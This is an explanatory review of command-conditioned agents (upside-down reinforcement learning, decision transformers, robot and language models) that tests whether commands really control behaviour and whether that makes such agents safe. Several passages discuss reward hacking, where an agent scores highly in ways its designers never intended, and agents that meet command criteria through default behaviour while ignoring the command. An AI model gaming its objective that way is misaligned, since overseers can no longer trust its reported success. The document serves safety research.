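# Controllability and explainability of command-conditioned agents, and what they guarantee about safety

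## Command-conditioned agents and the case for their safety

A command-conditioned agent is a program that has learned to act and takes an explicit instruction, or command, as one of its inputs. The command can be a numerical target (such as 200 points within 100 steps), a limit on some kind of harm, or a sentence in plain language. If training has worked, changing the command changes the agent's behavior. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. Its best-known forms are upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and the decision transformer (2021). Language-model agents that carry out written instructions have a similar structure.

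Some of the people who build command-conditioned agents expect them to be safer than conventional agents, because an agent that delivers what its operator asked for, in the amount requested, seems easier to predict and correct than one that maximizes a score. But safety is a separate property from following commands, and getting from one to the other takes several steps, any of which could fail.

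### Return as a target, return as an input

At each moment, a reinforcement-learning agent is in a *state* (such as the height, speed and tilt of a spacecraft), takes an *action* (such as firing an engine) and receives a *reward*, a number its designers use to mark how well things are going. The *return* is the total reward over a period, often a whole *episode*, which is one run from a starting state to an ending state. A *policy* is the rule that, in each state, picks an action or gives each action a probability.

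Conventional training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by learning a value function, which estimates how much return will follow from a given action in a given state; others adjust the policy directly. Both approaches set the goal during training. The trained policy acts to maximize return, and the operator has no input for requesting less return, or the same amount sooner.

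*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed reversing this arrangement, so that the agent takes a desired reward as input and outputs an action instead of predicting reward from actions. Its commands have the form "get so much reward within so much time". *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The paper counts an agent as successful if it "can correctly follow a large variety of commands", whereas a conventional agent succeeds by obtaining the best expected return. By the paper's standard, a request for a mediocre return is as legitimate as a request for a high one, and an agent that obtains more than the requested return has failed.

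### The behaviour function

What the agent learns is a *behaviour function*, B. It takes a state *s*, a desired return *d_r* and a desired horizon *d_h* (the number of steps allowed), and it gives each action *a* a probability:

$$B(a, s, d_r, d_h) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big[\,\text{first action is } a \;\big|\; \text{start in } s \text{ and collect } d_r \text{ in } d_h \text{ steps}\,\big]$$

The subscript π stands for whatever policy produced the experience. The expression gives the fraction of times the agent began with action *a*, among all the times it was in state *s* and went on to collect exactly *d_r* in *d_h* steps.

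The direction of that conditional is easy to misread. B does not give the chance that an action will bring about the desired return. It gives the chance that the action came first, given that the return did come about. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(a \mid d_r, s) \propto P(d_r \mid a, s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The probability B gives an action depends on both how reliably the action leads to the outcome and how often the old policy tried it. In a deterministic environment this does little harm, because any action with a positive probability can produce that outcome. In a stochastic environment, an action can have a high probability because of luck.

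With a stock of recorded episodes, B is just a ratio of counts. Call any run of consecutive steps within an episode a segment. Then

$$B(a, s, d_r, d_h) = \frac{N^a(s, d_r, d_h)}{N(s, d_r, d_h)}$$

where N counts the segments that start in *s*, last *d_h* steps and total *d_r*, and N^a counts those among them whose first action was *a*.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a deterministic environment that has four states. In s0, action a1 gives a reward of 2 and leads to s1, while action a2 gives a reward of 1 and leads to s2, where the episode ends. The only action in s1 is a3, which gives a reward of −1 and leads to s3, where the episode also ends. Episodes may start in s0 or s1, so only three are possible: s0 → s2, s0 → s1 → s3, and s1 → s3. They contain five segments, which fill the four rows of the behaviour function. The last column lists the episodes each row comes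 from.

| State | Desired return | Desired horizon | Action | Where the row comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | 1 | a1 | first step of s0 → s1 → s3 |
| s0 | 1 | 1 | a2 | s0 → s2 |
| s0 | 1 | 2 | a1 | all of s0 → s1 → s3 |
| s1 | −1 | 1 | a3 | last step of s0 → s1 → s3, and all of s1 → s3 |

The second and third rows have the same state and the same desired return, and they still call for different actions. One point in a single step means a2. One point over two steps means a1, because 2 − 1 = 1. A conventional agent in s0 would have nothing to choose between, since both routes total 1. (If it used a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which many algorithms shrink later rewards, it would prefer a1, because 2 − γ is more than 1. Schmidhuber counts the absence of this distortion among the advantages of the upside-down approach.)

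Each row in this example lists only one action because of the particular rewards used. If a2 gave 2 points instead of 1, the command "2 points in one step" would fit both a1 and a2, and each would get a probability of one half.

The table also has gaps. No segment starts in s0 and totals 3, so for that command the ratio is 0/0. In any realistic environment, almost every combination of state and command is such a gap, which is one reason Srivastava and colleagues replace the table with a learned function, usually a neural network. The network is meant to generalise. For example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times should infer that a faster ball takes a harder hit. But the network will also return an answer for impossible commands, such as 3 points from s0, with no sign that the answer is a guess.

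### How upside-down reinforcement learning trains an agent

Training starts with a few episodes of random actions, which are stored in a replay buffer. Most of these episodes achieve little, but *hindsight relabelling* makes them useful by treating whatever an episode did achieve as though it had been commanded. The algorithm picks an episode and two moments in it, t1 and t2, and adds up the reward that the agent collected between them. It records that sum and the elapsed time as the command at t1, and treats the action that the agent took at t1 as the correct response. Leslie Kaelbling introduced this kind of relabelling in 1993, and later researchers used it inside conventional reinforcement learning, whereas Srivastava and colleagues rely on it entirely.

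Relabelling squeezes a great deal out of a little experience. By Schmidhuber's count, a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples, one for each pair of moments. (The 2019 experiments used only segments that ran to the end of an episode. That discards most of the examples, but it suits tasks where the final total is what counts.)

The next step is ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to train image classifiers. The network receives a state and a relabelled command, and outputs a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of the action the agent actually took, and does not involve predicting or maximising rewards.

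The procedure described so far does not favour high returns. For tasks where people want a good score, Srivastava and colleagues add two biases. The buffer keeps only the best episodes, and the algorithm then sets slightly higher targets. It draws each new desired return at random from the range between the mean return of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it, and sets the horizon to their average length. They acknowledge that, because of the first bias, the agent may no longer reliably obey commands for low returns by the end of training, since it saw such episodes only at the start. This matters for safety because an operator who wants the agent to hold back will be issuing commands for low returns.

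*Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran et al., 2022) describes the result as two agents in one, a worker that carries out commands and a manager that issues them. During training, the manager is the small sampling rule above. In use, it may be a person or another program. The division matters because the worker can carry out commands flawlessly even when the manager's commands are harmful.

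When the agent acts, the command changes as it goes. After every step the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return and takes one off the horizon:

$$d_r \leftarrow d_r - r, \qquad d_h \leftarrow d_h - 1$$

Suppose the agent in the toy environment is in s0 with the command "1 point in two steps". The third row of the table gives a1, which earns 2 points and takes the agent to s1. The agent is now one point over the commanded total, so the command becomes "−1 point in one step". The fourth row gives a3, which loses one point and brings the total to 1, as commanded.

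Subtracting a negative reward from the desired return raises it, and a run of negative rewards can raise it beyond what the agent can achieve. When they evaluate an agent, Srivastava and colleagues therefore cap the desired return at an estimated maximum and keep the horizon at 1 or more. Among common benchmarks, they found the problem only in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

The new episodes go into the buffer and the loop starts again. The method works well enough to take seriously. On LunarLander it solved the task but did worse than one of the two conventional algorithms it was compared with. It clearly beat both on TakeCover, a video-game task, and beat two of three on a simulated swimmer. On a double pendulum it learned much more slowly than the conventional algorithms, and some runs never solved the task. When the experimenters withheld all reward until the last step of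 each episode, the conventional algorithms became unstable, learned very slowly or failed outright, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance. The return obtained by the trained LunarLander agent also rose and fell with the return commanded.

A command can specify a range of rewards instead of an exact figure. Schmidhuber proposed a "more than" command, which the agent learns by relabelling an episode with half or three quarters of the reward it earned, and Ashley and colleagues trained agents on "more than", "less than" and "exactly". A command can also determine all the weights of the network that acts. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) train a second network to generate those weights from a desired return.

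### Decision transformers and language models

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) reaches nearly the same design by starting from language modelling. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network that predicts the next word in a text, and treats an episode as a text with three entries per step: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the reward still to come before the episode ends, so it is a hindsight label. The network learns to predict each action from the entries before it. In use, the operator sets a target return at the start, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. In one example, the task was to find the shortest path through a network of points. The model trained only on random walks, but it produced optimal paths when given the highest possible return as its target.

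In practice, a decision transformer differs mainly in that it learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat it as essentially a single pass through the upside-down loop. Its input also includes a long history of targets, called returns-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest return-to-go affects the choice of action, and they got better performance by dropping the rest.

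A decision transformer also receives no horizon, which limits the operator's control in the toy environment. Two of the environment's three episodes start in s0, and both have a return-to-go of 1. A decision transformer trained on them would learn to pick a1 and a2 with equal probability when asked for 1 point. An operator who can set a horizon can choose between the two routes.

The command can describe the reward function instead of an amount of reward. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one agent learns from the same experience scored under many different reward specifications. A command can also steer a language model. One method tested in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* is conditional training, in which a scoring program, such as a detector of toxic text, rates the training data and the model learns to predict text given its score. The paper calls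 this method "reminiscent of decision transformer". The model learns from both good and bad text, and the score is then used to steer it away from the bad.

Language-model agents fit the pattern more loosely. The state is the conversation so far plus any tool outputs, the command is a written instruction or set of rules, and the action is the next message or tool call. A written instruction has no running total to subtract from, and adding up rewards can't show whether an agent has followed an instruction such as "be discreet".

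### Who says that these agents are safer

Researchers have different reasons for hoping that command-conditioned agents will be safe. Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, focus on the form of the model. Upside-down reinforcement learning turns acting into supervised learning, so any supervised method can in principle supply the behaviour function. They replace the neural network with collections of decision trees, which people can inspect more easily, and present this as a step towards "more transparent, safe, and robust RL". On three simple control tasks, they measured how much return the agents obtained and which inputs mattered most to their choices. These results give some evidence of transparency, but the experiments did not test safety.

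The boldest wording comes from *Low-Latency Language-Action Foundation Models via Upside-Down RL* (Sawala, 2025), a University of Groningen bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the researchers behind the tree-based work. A student thesis carries limited authority, but this one states an argument that published papers tend to leave implicit. Sawala argues that conventional agents learn what people want only indirectly, by matching a reward function. That invites *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly in a way its designers never intended. In Sawala's view, agents that learn from commands would behave in ways "more directly aligned with human intent", and an operator who can specify any return and horizon at the time of use ends up "sidestepping the alignment issues of standard RL".

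The word "alignment" has two meanings there. In the thesis's experiments, it means how close the obtained reward is to the commanded reward, which is measurable and fairly modest. In the safety argument, it means agreement with what people want. Good experimental results would support the safety argument only if the commanded reward represented what the operator cared about, and that reward comes from a reward function, which is the kind of thing reward hacking exploits.

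SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, makes a different argument that does not rely on interpretability. It holds that maximising an objective is unsafe unless the objective perfectly matches what people want, so it designs agents that meet stated constraints, or "aspirations", instead. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) supports this approach by citing reward hacking and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The aspiration works as an instruction to the agent. The paper lists decision transformers among related designs because they also aim for a particular return rather than the largest one.

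The best argument for the safety of these agents seems to be that they can be given a moderate target. A flawed measure usually does the most damage at its extremes, and a moderate target gives the agent less reason to pursue them. But this benefit depends on the command. The standard training loop repeatedly sets commands above the best returns so far, and an operator who commands the highest return on record gets an agent that acts much like a maximiser.

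The Alignment Forum post *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that, for future systems with general, human-level abilities, obedience is a safer aim than instilling the right values. Nobody would have to settle ethics first, and the system would stop when told to. The post acknowledges that this approach reduces the problem of misstated goals without fully solving it, and that it worsens another problem, since humans would remain in control and could ask for harmful things.

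The inventors of the method were more cautious than some of its later advocates. Srivastava and colleagues warn at the end of their paper that agents of this family "can behave in unexpected ways", and they call for rigorous tests in safe environments and safeguards against unintended behaviour. Their concern applies especially to their own method, upside-down reinforcement learning, because it relies on neural networks more directly than conventional algorithms do, and theory explains such networks poorly even in supervised learning. Chen and colleagues also worry about bad actors, because a decision transformer generates behaviour from a desired return, and whoever designs the reward can therefore steer it towards behaviour that nobody else intended. They describe the errors that transformers make in such settings as underexplored.

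### The argument in five premises

None of these authors makes the whole argument, and several would reject parts of it. The version below combines points they do make.

1. Changing the command changes what the agent does.
2. The outcome matches the command.
3. The command expresses what the user wants.
4. The command, or the form of the model, shows why the agent acts as it does.
5. An agent with these four properties stays within safe limits.

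If all five hold, command-conditioned agents are safe. The first two are working assumptions of upside-down reinforcement learning and the decision transformer, and the papers introducing both methods offered experiments in support. The third comes from Sawala. The fourth comes mainly from Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, though the idea that a command doubles as an explanation ("it did that because I asked for 200 points") comes naturally to anyone who uses such an agent. The fifth is hardly argued for in this literature, but is implicit in phrases that put "transparent" and "safe" side by side.

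The second premise is much stronger than the first, since an agent may change its behavior whenever the command changes and still miss the target every time. The third is about people and the languages in which they give commands, so training an agent to satisfy the first two cannot establish it. An agent could satisfy the fourth but not the second, since a table of rules can be short and still produce the wrong return.

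The toy environment shows that an agent can have the first four and still be unsafe. Suppose that the machine might injure somebody in s1. The behaviour function responds to commands, achieves every return in the table exactly, and is easy to read. But if a user asks for 1 point in two steps, the agent goes through s1.

A defender could answer that premise 3 has failed here, since the user surely did not want an injury and the command therefore left something out. That is a fair reply, but it strengthens the premise from "the command expresses what the user wants" to "the command expresses everything the user wants, including every harm to avoid", and a return and a horizon cannot express all that. It also does not cover harm to a bystander whom the user does not care about. Premise 5 might be easier to defend in a comparative form, on which agents with the four properties are merely safer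 than maximisers of the same reward. But that conclusion is too weak for anyone who needs to know that the machine will stay out of s1.

The following sections test the premises, beginning with the least demanding of them: whether the command makes any difference to what the agent does.

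## Controllability as a measurable effect of the command

The first premise is only that changing the command changes what the agent does. It is false for some agents, including some that have met every obedience target their designers set. People miss this partly because "controllability" has several meanings, and the usual measurements don't capture the one that matters here.

### Three meanings of controllability

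In control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can steer it from any starting state to any target in a given set. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, apply this definition to language and image models. They treat a conversation as a control process. The state is the text so far, the inputs *u* are the user's prompts, and a measuring function turns each answer into a value *y*, such as its length. The reachable set from a starting state *x*₀ after *t* turns is

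$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y \;:\; \text{some inputs } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y \,\}$$

The model is controllable on a set of targets if, for some *t*, the reachable set from each starting state equals the set of targets. Nobody can try every prompt, so Cheng and colleagues sample prompts at random and prove how many are enough. If there are ten possible outcomes, 104 samples give a 95% chance of seeing every outcome that comes up at least 5% of the time. In their experiments, controllability was fragile and varied a good deal with the model and task.

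This definition requires only that some input produces the desired output. A car whose steering wheel turns it the wrong way is controllable in this sense, because a driver who knows about the fault can still reach any street. The definition does not require the output to follow directly from the input, a separate property that Cheng and colleagues call calibration.

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability differently, as the property that allows a controller, who may be a person or an external program, to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. The system must be able to show its state to the controller and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. The document calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and much of it concerns the handover of control from one controller to another.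 An agent that follows its opening command perfectly would not meet this definition if nobody could interrupt it afterwards. A status display and a working stop button could be enough for a robot to meet it, even if the robot ignores every spoken instruction.

The first premise needs a third meaning, on which a command is controllable to the extent that it has a causal effect. Let *Y* be some measurable feature of what the agent does next, and let *c* and *c′* be two commands that somebody could issue in the same state *s*. The effect of issuing *c* instead of *c′* is

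$$\Delta(c, c'; s) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid s, \text{do}(c)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid s, \text{do}(c')\,]$$

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the command rather than searching records for cases where someone happened to issue it. The effect depends on which two commands are compared, the state, and the choice of *Y*, and it can be large in one state and zero in another.

In state s0 of the toy environment from the previous section, switching the command from "1 point in one step" to "1 point in two steps" changes the action from a2 to a1. In s1 the agent has only one action, so no command has any effect, yet the agent fulfills the command "−1 point in one step" every time.

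### A command that succeeds without doing anything

The same thing can happen where the agent does have a choice. Suppose a game-playing agent accepts the command "stay back", which succeeds if most of its units remain in their own half. A tester issues the command in 1,000 games, and it succeeds in 800. The tester then returns to the same 1,000 positions and issues "advance" instead. In 800 of them, most of the units still remain in their own half. "Stay back" therefore has a success rate of 80% but an effect of 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

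Suppose that a second command, "build a tower", succeeds 30% of the time, and that the agent builds a tower 2% of the time when told to do something else. The command's effect is 0.28. Judged by success rates, the second command needs more work than the first, although only the second gives the user any control.

Some robot models perform almost as well without an instruction as with one. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, on a standard set of simulated tasks with different objects. It succeeded 98.4% of the time with the instruction and 98.2% of the time without it. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never saw an instruction, in training or in testing, succeeded on 44.6% of trials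 across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. The paper calls this an "illusion of instruction following".

### Sixteen commands in a strategy game

The most direct comparison of success rates with effects comes from Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*. They trained an agent to play MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which workers gather resources and build barracks that produce light, heavy or ranged fighting units. Heavy units tend to beat light ones, light ones beat ranged ones, and ranged ones beat heavy ones.

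A single neural network, the executor, moves all the units. Its command has four slots. The economy slot has four options (GROW, for example, is a request for more workers), army composition has six, military posture has four, and worker policy has two. The worker policies are ECON_ONLY, which keeps the workers at home, and HARASS, which sends them into the enemy's half. That makes 16 options and 192 combinations. A second program, the strategist, chooses the combination during play.

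Each command has a criterion that a program can check from the state of the game. HEAVY succeeds if the agent produces at least three new fighting units and at least 75% of them are heavy. OFFENSE succeeds if the army is on the attack for at least half of the time that counts. The executor learned to play well subject to a success rate of at least 0.8 for each command. To enforce this, the training algorithm gave every command a weight λ, which determined how much obeying that command mattered relative to playing well, and kept adjusting it:

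$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(0.8 - \bar\rho)$$

Here ρ̄ is the command's recent success rate and η is a small step size. Within fixed bounds, a command gains weight when its success rate is below the target and loses weight when it is above. By the end of training, all 16 success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00.

Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the commands had any effect. They froze the executor, removed the strategist and began every game with the same commands. Once the agent had a base, a barracks, four workers and a fighting unit, they installed either a reference combination (HOLD, LIGHT, DEFENSE and ECON_ONLY) or a version of it with one slot changed. They paired games with the same random seed and compared them over roughly the next 300 time steps, measuring units and positions directly instead of reusing the success criteria. The test used 134 games against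 three opponents.

| Command | Success rate in training | Outcome measured in the test | With this command | With the reference command | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | number of workers added | 2.23 | 0.91 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | proportion of new fighting units that were heavy | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| RANGED | 0.80 | proportion of new fighting units that were ranged | 1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
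| OFFENSE | 0.79 | how far forward the army stood, from 0 (own base) to 1 (enemy base) | 0.463 | 0.469 | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.006) |
| HARASS | 0.79 | proportion of workers who were in the enemy's half | 0.088 | 0.109 | −0.021 (−0.067 to 0.023) |

HEAVY had the lowest success rate of all 16 commands, but it completely determined what the barracks produced. OFFENSE and HARASS had no measurable effect. The success rates of RANGED (0.80) and OFFENSE (0.79) were too close to distinguish the two commands.

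The result for HARASS also applies to ECON_ONLY, because an effect is always a difference between two commands. The worker slot has only those two options, so it gave the operator no measurable control over where the workers went. The posture slot is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to restrain the agent. DEFENSE finished training with a success rate of 0.96, but in mid-game positions that the experimenters constructed, the army advanced equally far under every posture command.

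These numbers are more reliable for some comparisons than for others. Against one opponent, coacAI, all 40 pairs of games were identical up to the intervention, which makes for a clean comparison. The other two opponents play with some randomness from the start, and only 1 of 67 pairs against them reached matching states. Six of the 16 commands were not used in the 134 games. Each method was also trained only once, so the intervals describe variation between games, not between training runs, and a second run might have produced an agent that obeys OFFENSE and ignores GROW.

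The perfect scores for HEAVY and RANGED also come partly from the network's design. A separate part of the network receives only the command, sets the preferences for producing each type of fighting unit, and adds a fixed bonus for the requested type. The design includes no such mechanism for GROW, so GROW's smaller effect is better evidence that the executor learned to follow a command.

### Why the success rate missed it

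Leenders and colleagues trace the failure to three causes. The first is that a success rate depends on where the command is issued. OFFENSE becomes available only once the agent has an army, and its success rate in training came mostly from situations where its criterion was easy to meet. The agent met the criterion in 8 of 8 attempts in the constructed positions, which had six units, but in 0 of 8 in the test games against coacAI, which start soon after the opening. The figure of 0.79 reflects the mix of situations that came up in training.

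An agent can also meet a command's criterion through its default behaviour. An agent that is trying to win will keep most of its workers harvesting, which is roughly what ECON_ONLY requires. The agent met the HARASS criterion in 15 of 22 attempts, although it sent no more workers forward than it did without the command.

The third cause is that the strategist stops issuing useless commands. If OFFENSE changes nothing, the strategist wins no more games with it than with the default and has little reason to pick it. In the last tenth of training, OFFENSE appeared in 3% of plans against coacAI. The algorithm updates a command's weight only when a batch of games contains at least five completed attempts, so a command that the strategist no longer issues stops being corrected.

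To fix this, they keep the training objective but measure the rate in the formula for λ with paired interventions instead. That should be practical in a simulator, which can replay a game with the same seed. A physical robot never returns to exactly the same state, so its testers have to repeat trials and compare averages.

### Why networks ignore commands

Supervised training rewards a network for using an input only if the input helps to predict the right output. This can be made exact. Write *A* for the action in the training data, *S* for the state and *C* for the command. With the usual training loss (cross-entropy), the lowest average error a network can reach from the state alone is the entropy H(A | S), a measure of how uncertain the action remains once the state is known. With the command as well, it is H(A | S, C). The most that a network can gain by using the command is therefore

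$$H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, C) = I(A; C \mid S)$$

which is the information that the command carries about the action beyond what the state already reveals. Suppose that in some state the command is "high return" in half of the data, and the agent then always goes left, while in the other half it is "low return", and the agent always goes right. Using the command saves one full bit of error per example. If "low return" accounts for only 5% of the data, the saving falls to 0.29 bits, and a network that ignores the command still predicts the action correctly 95% of the time. Upside-down reinforcement learning drifts towards this second case when its buffer keeps only the best episodes.

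In 2019, Srivastava and colleagues at first joined the command to the observation as one long input and got "very inconsistent results". Their explanation was that a network can reduce its error while giving the command very low weights, especially early in training, when the agent's experience has little variety. When the inputs are joined this way, the first layer computes something like *f*(*Vo* + *Uc* + *q*), where *o* is the observation, *c* is the command, *U* and *V* are learned weights, *q* is a learned constant and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. The command therefore only shifts each unit's input up or down.

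They had more success with layers in which the command multiplies the observation. In the gated version, the command sets a dial between 0 and 1 for each feature that the network extracts from the observation:

$$g = \sigma(Uc + p), \qquad x = f(Vo + q), \qquad y = x \cdot g$$

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bilinear version goes further and computes the layer's weights from the command:

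$$W = Uc + p, \qquad b = Vc + q, \qquad y = f(Wo + b)$$

(with the numbers in *W* arranged as a matrix). Srivastava and colleagues found that both designs made training considerably more reliable. They conclude that the training objective is not enough on its own and that designers also need to choose a type of model in which the right action depends strongly on the command.

These designs encourage a network to use the command but don't guarantee that it will. If training drives *U* to zero, the gate becomes a constant and the command again has no effect. (In the bilinear version, *V* must also go to zero.) This is a practical concern, because two of the MicroRTS executor's four slots had no measurable effect even though all four pass through a multiplicative layer of the same general kind.

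Chance matters as well. For the LunarLander agent whose returns rose and fell with the command, the correlation between the two was about 0.98. But when Srivastava and colleagues trained two agents on the delayed-reward version of the task, changing nothing except the random seed, only one followed the commanded return closely. The other scored above 200 for most commands and did worse only when the command was very low. A demonstration of control therefore applies to the particular agent tested, and has to be repeated after retraining. (Some decision transformers also barely react to their target return, which the next section covers.)

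Fang and colleagues attribute robot models' tendency to ignore instructions to their training examples. Demonstrations in a given scene usually cover only a few of the tasks possible there, so the image is enough to identify the task. Their results fit this explanation well. The LIBERO-Goal tasks keep the scene fixed and vary the goal mainly through language. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on these tasks fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, but it hardly changed on the set with different objects.

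When given new, feasible instructions in familiar scenes, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6% of the time. A stronger model, π0.5, carried out the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. In one group of tasks, removing the object that belonged to the old task raised the average success rate on the new tasks from 20% to 40%.

Their partial remedy is a paired comparison that runs while the robot works. At each decision, the program computes an action with the instruction, *a*(with), and another without it, *a*(without), from the same camera images. It then exaggerates the difference by a factor ω:

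$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

The version that used a separately trained vision-only model raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, but raised OpenVLA-OFT's only from 0.4% to 2.1%. The smaller gain is roughly what one would expect, since OpenVLA-OFT hardly responds to instructions and there is little response to amplify.

### Paired tests for language models

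Written instructions make the paired test harder to interpret, because changing what a sentence means also changes its words, and language models react to wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was switched, and 14.1% when a sentence in each question was merely paraphrased. The first figure is therefore little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

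They propose subtracting this background. Let *d* measure how far the model's probabilities for its possible answers move between two prompts. For an original prompt *p*, a deliberately altered prompt *p′* and a paraphrase *p″*, the quantity to test is

$$d(p, p') - d(p, p'')$$

averaged over many prompts, with the paraphrase changing about as many words as the alteration does. Yang and colleagues used this approach to recheck an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. The method can still find real effects, and it detected a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from their biographies.

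They studied details that should not affect the answer, but the same control works for commands, which should. If a user replaces "be brief" with "be thorough", the answer should change clearly more than if they replace it with "keep it short". It helps to compare probabilities, because a tester who only counts changed final answers will miss the effect of a command that lowers the chance of a "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85.

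### Effects of the wrong size or in the wrong direction

A paired test that finds a difference establishes the first premise for the commands, agent and states tested, but it doesn't show that the change was the one the user asked for. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a real effect can differ from the request. They asked language models to rewrite texts and scored the results from 0 to 1 on each of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. *Miscalibration* is how far the change in the requested direction overshoots or falls short, as a fraction of the change requested. *Side effects* are changes the user didn't ask for, as a fraction of the total change.

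Suppose a user asks for a text to become harder to read by 0.4 and no more formal, and the model raises both difficulty and formality by 0.3. The miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so the side effect is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. The command produced three quarters of the requested change in difficulty, but it also produced an equally large change in formality that the user did not want.

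Those figures are invented, but real models show the same pattern. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, had a median side effect of 0.718, and it tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were not much smaller. Training a smaller model to control just reading difficulty and formality cut its average miscalibration from 0.99 to 0.29, while its side effects stayed about the same (0.15 before and 0.16 after). All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows that training can improve calibration without reducing side effects.

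A command can also change what an agent does without making it do what was asked. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot models in simulation by moving objects or by asking for a different object in the same scene. Three of the models went to the same place whatever the instruction. The other three, all from the π family, responded when the instruction changed and would have passed a simple test for an effect. But they mostly reached for the spot where the requested object had been during training, even when it was now somewhere else. In one test with moved objects, π0.5 closed its gripper on the right object in only 42 of 200 attempts.

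Zhang and colleagues found the cause in π0.5 by blocking connections inside the network. The instruction influences the arm by two routes, one through the camera image and one directly to the part of the network that generates actions. Under a stricter count, the unmodified model reached the moved object 29 times in 200. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the instruction directed the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old location through the direct route. In the original scenes the two locations coincide, so testing only those scenes could not have revealed the conflict. Even with the direct route blocked, the model reached the object there in 199 of 200 attempts.

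## Predictability and the match between command and outcome

The second premise, that the outcome matches the command, is simple to test when the command is a target return. The tester runs the agent on a range of targets and plots the return obtained against the return commanded. A perfect agent's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Command accuracy is how close the points come to that line.

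### Accuracy, correlation and spread

The correlation coefficient for such a plot measures how closely the points follow a straight line, which need not be the diagonal. If an agent always delivers half the return its operator asks for, commands of 100, 200 and 300 produce returns of 50, 100 and 150. The correlation is exactly 1, although the agent misses by 100 points on average.

An agent that always achieves half the commanded number is perfectly predictable, and an operator who knows the ratio can compensate by doubling every command. That stops working once the doubled command goes beyond anything in the training data. Predictability also doesn't help an operator who expects the outcome to match the command.

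*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains a milder example of the problem. An agent moves through a maze and earns more reward per step the closer it is to a goal. With targets of 10, 40 and 80, it obtained 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. The correlation between target and outcome across these three episodes is about 0.97, yet the agent collected nearly four times the lowest target. Pei and colleagues use the example to show that the command has an effect, which it does. But the largest miss came at the lowest target, and an operator would use a low target to restrain the agent.

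Averages can hide errors too. If an agent commanded to collect 200 points gets 0 in half of its episodes and 400 in the other half, its average lies exactly on the diagonal and every single episode misses by 200. For a commanded return *c* and an obtained return *G*, the mean squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G - c)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[G] - c\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$$

The first part is the distance of the average outcome from the diagonal, and the second is the spread across single episodes. Someone who runs a thousand simulated games may care mainly about the first, but the spread also matters to someone who runs a real machine once, because they get only one draw from the distribution.

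The average return and its spread can respond differently to the command. In TakeCover, a video game in which the 2019 upside-down reinforcement learning agents did well, the agent earns a point for every step it survives while monsters appear at random and shoot at it. When Srivastava and colleagues raised the desired return, the average return barely changed and the standard deviation grew. Sawala saw something similar in a maze with random starting points and goals, where some episodes fulfilled a high command and others failed entirely under the same command.

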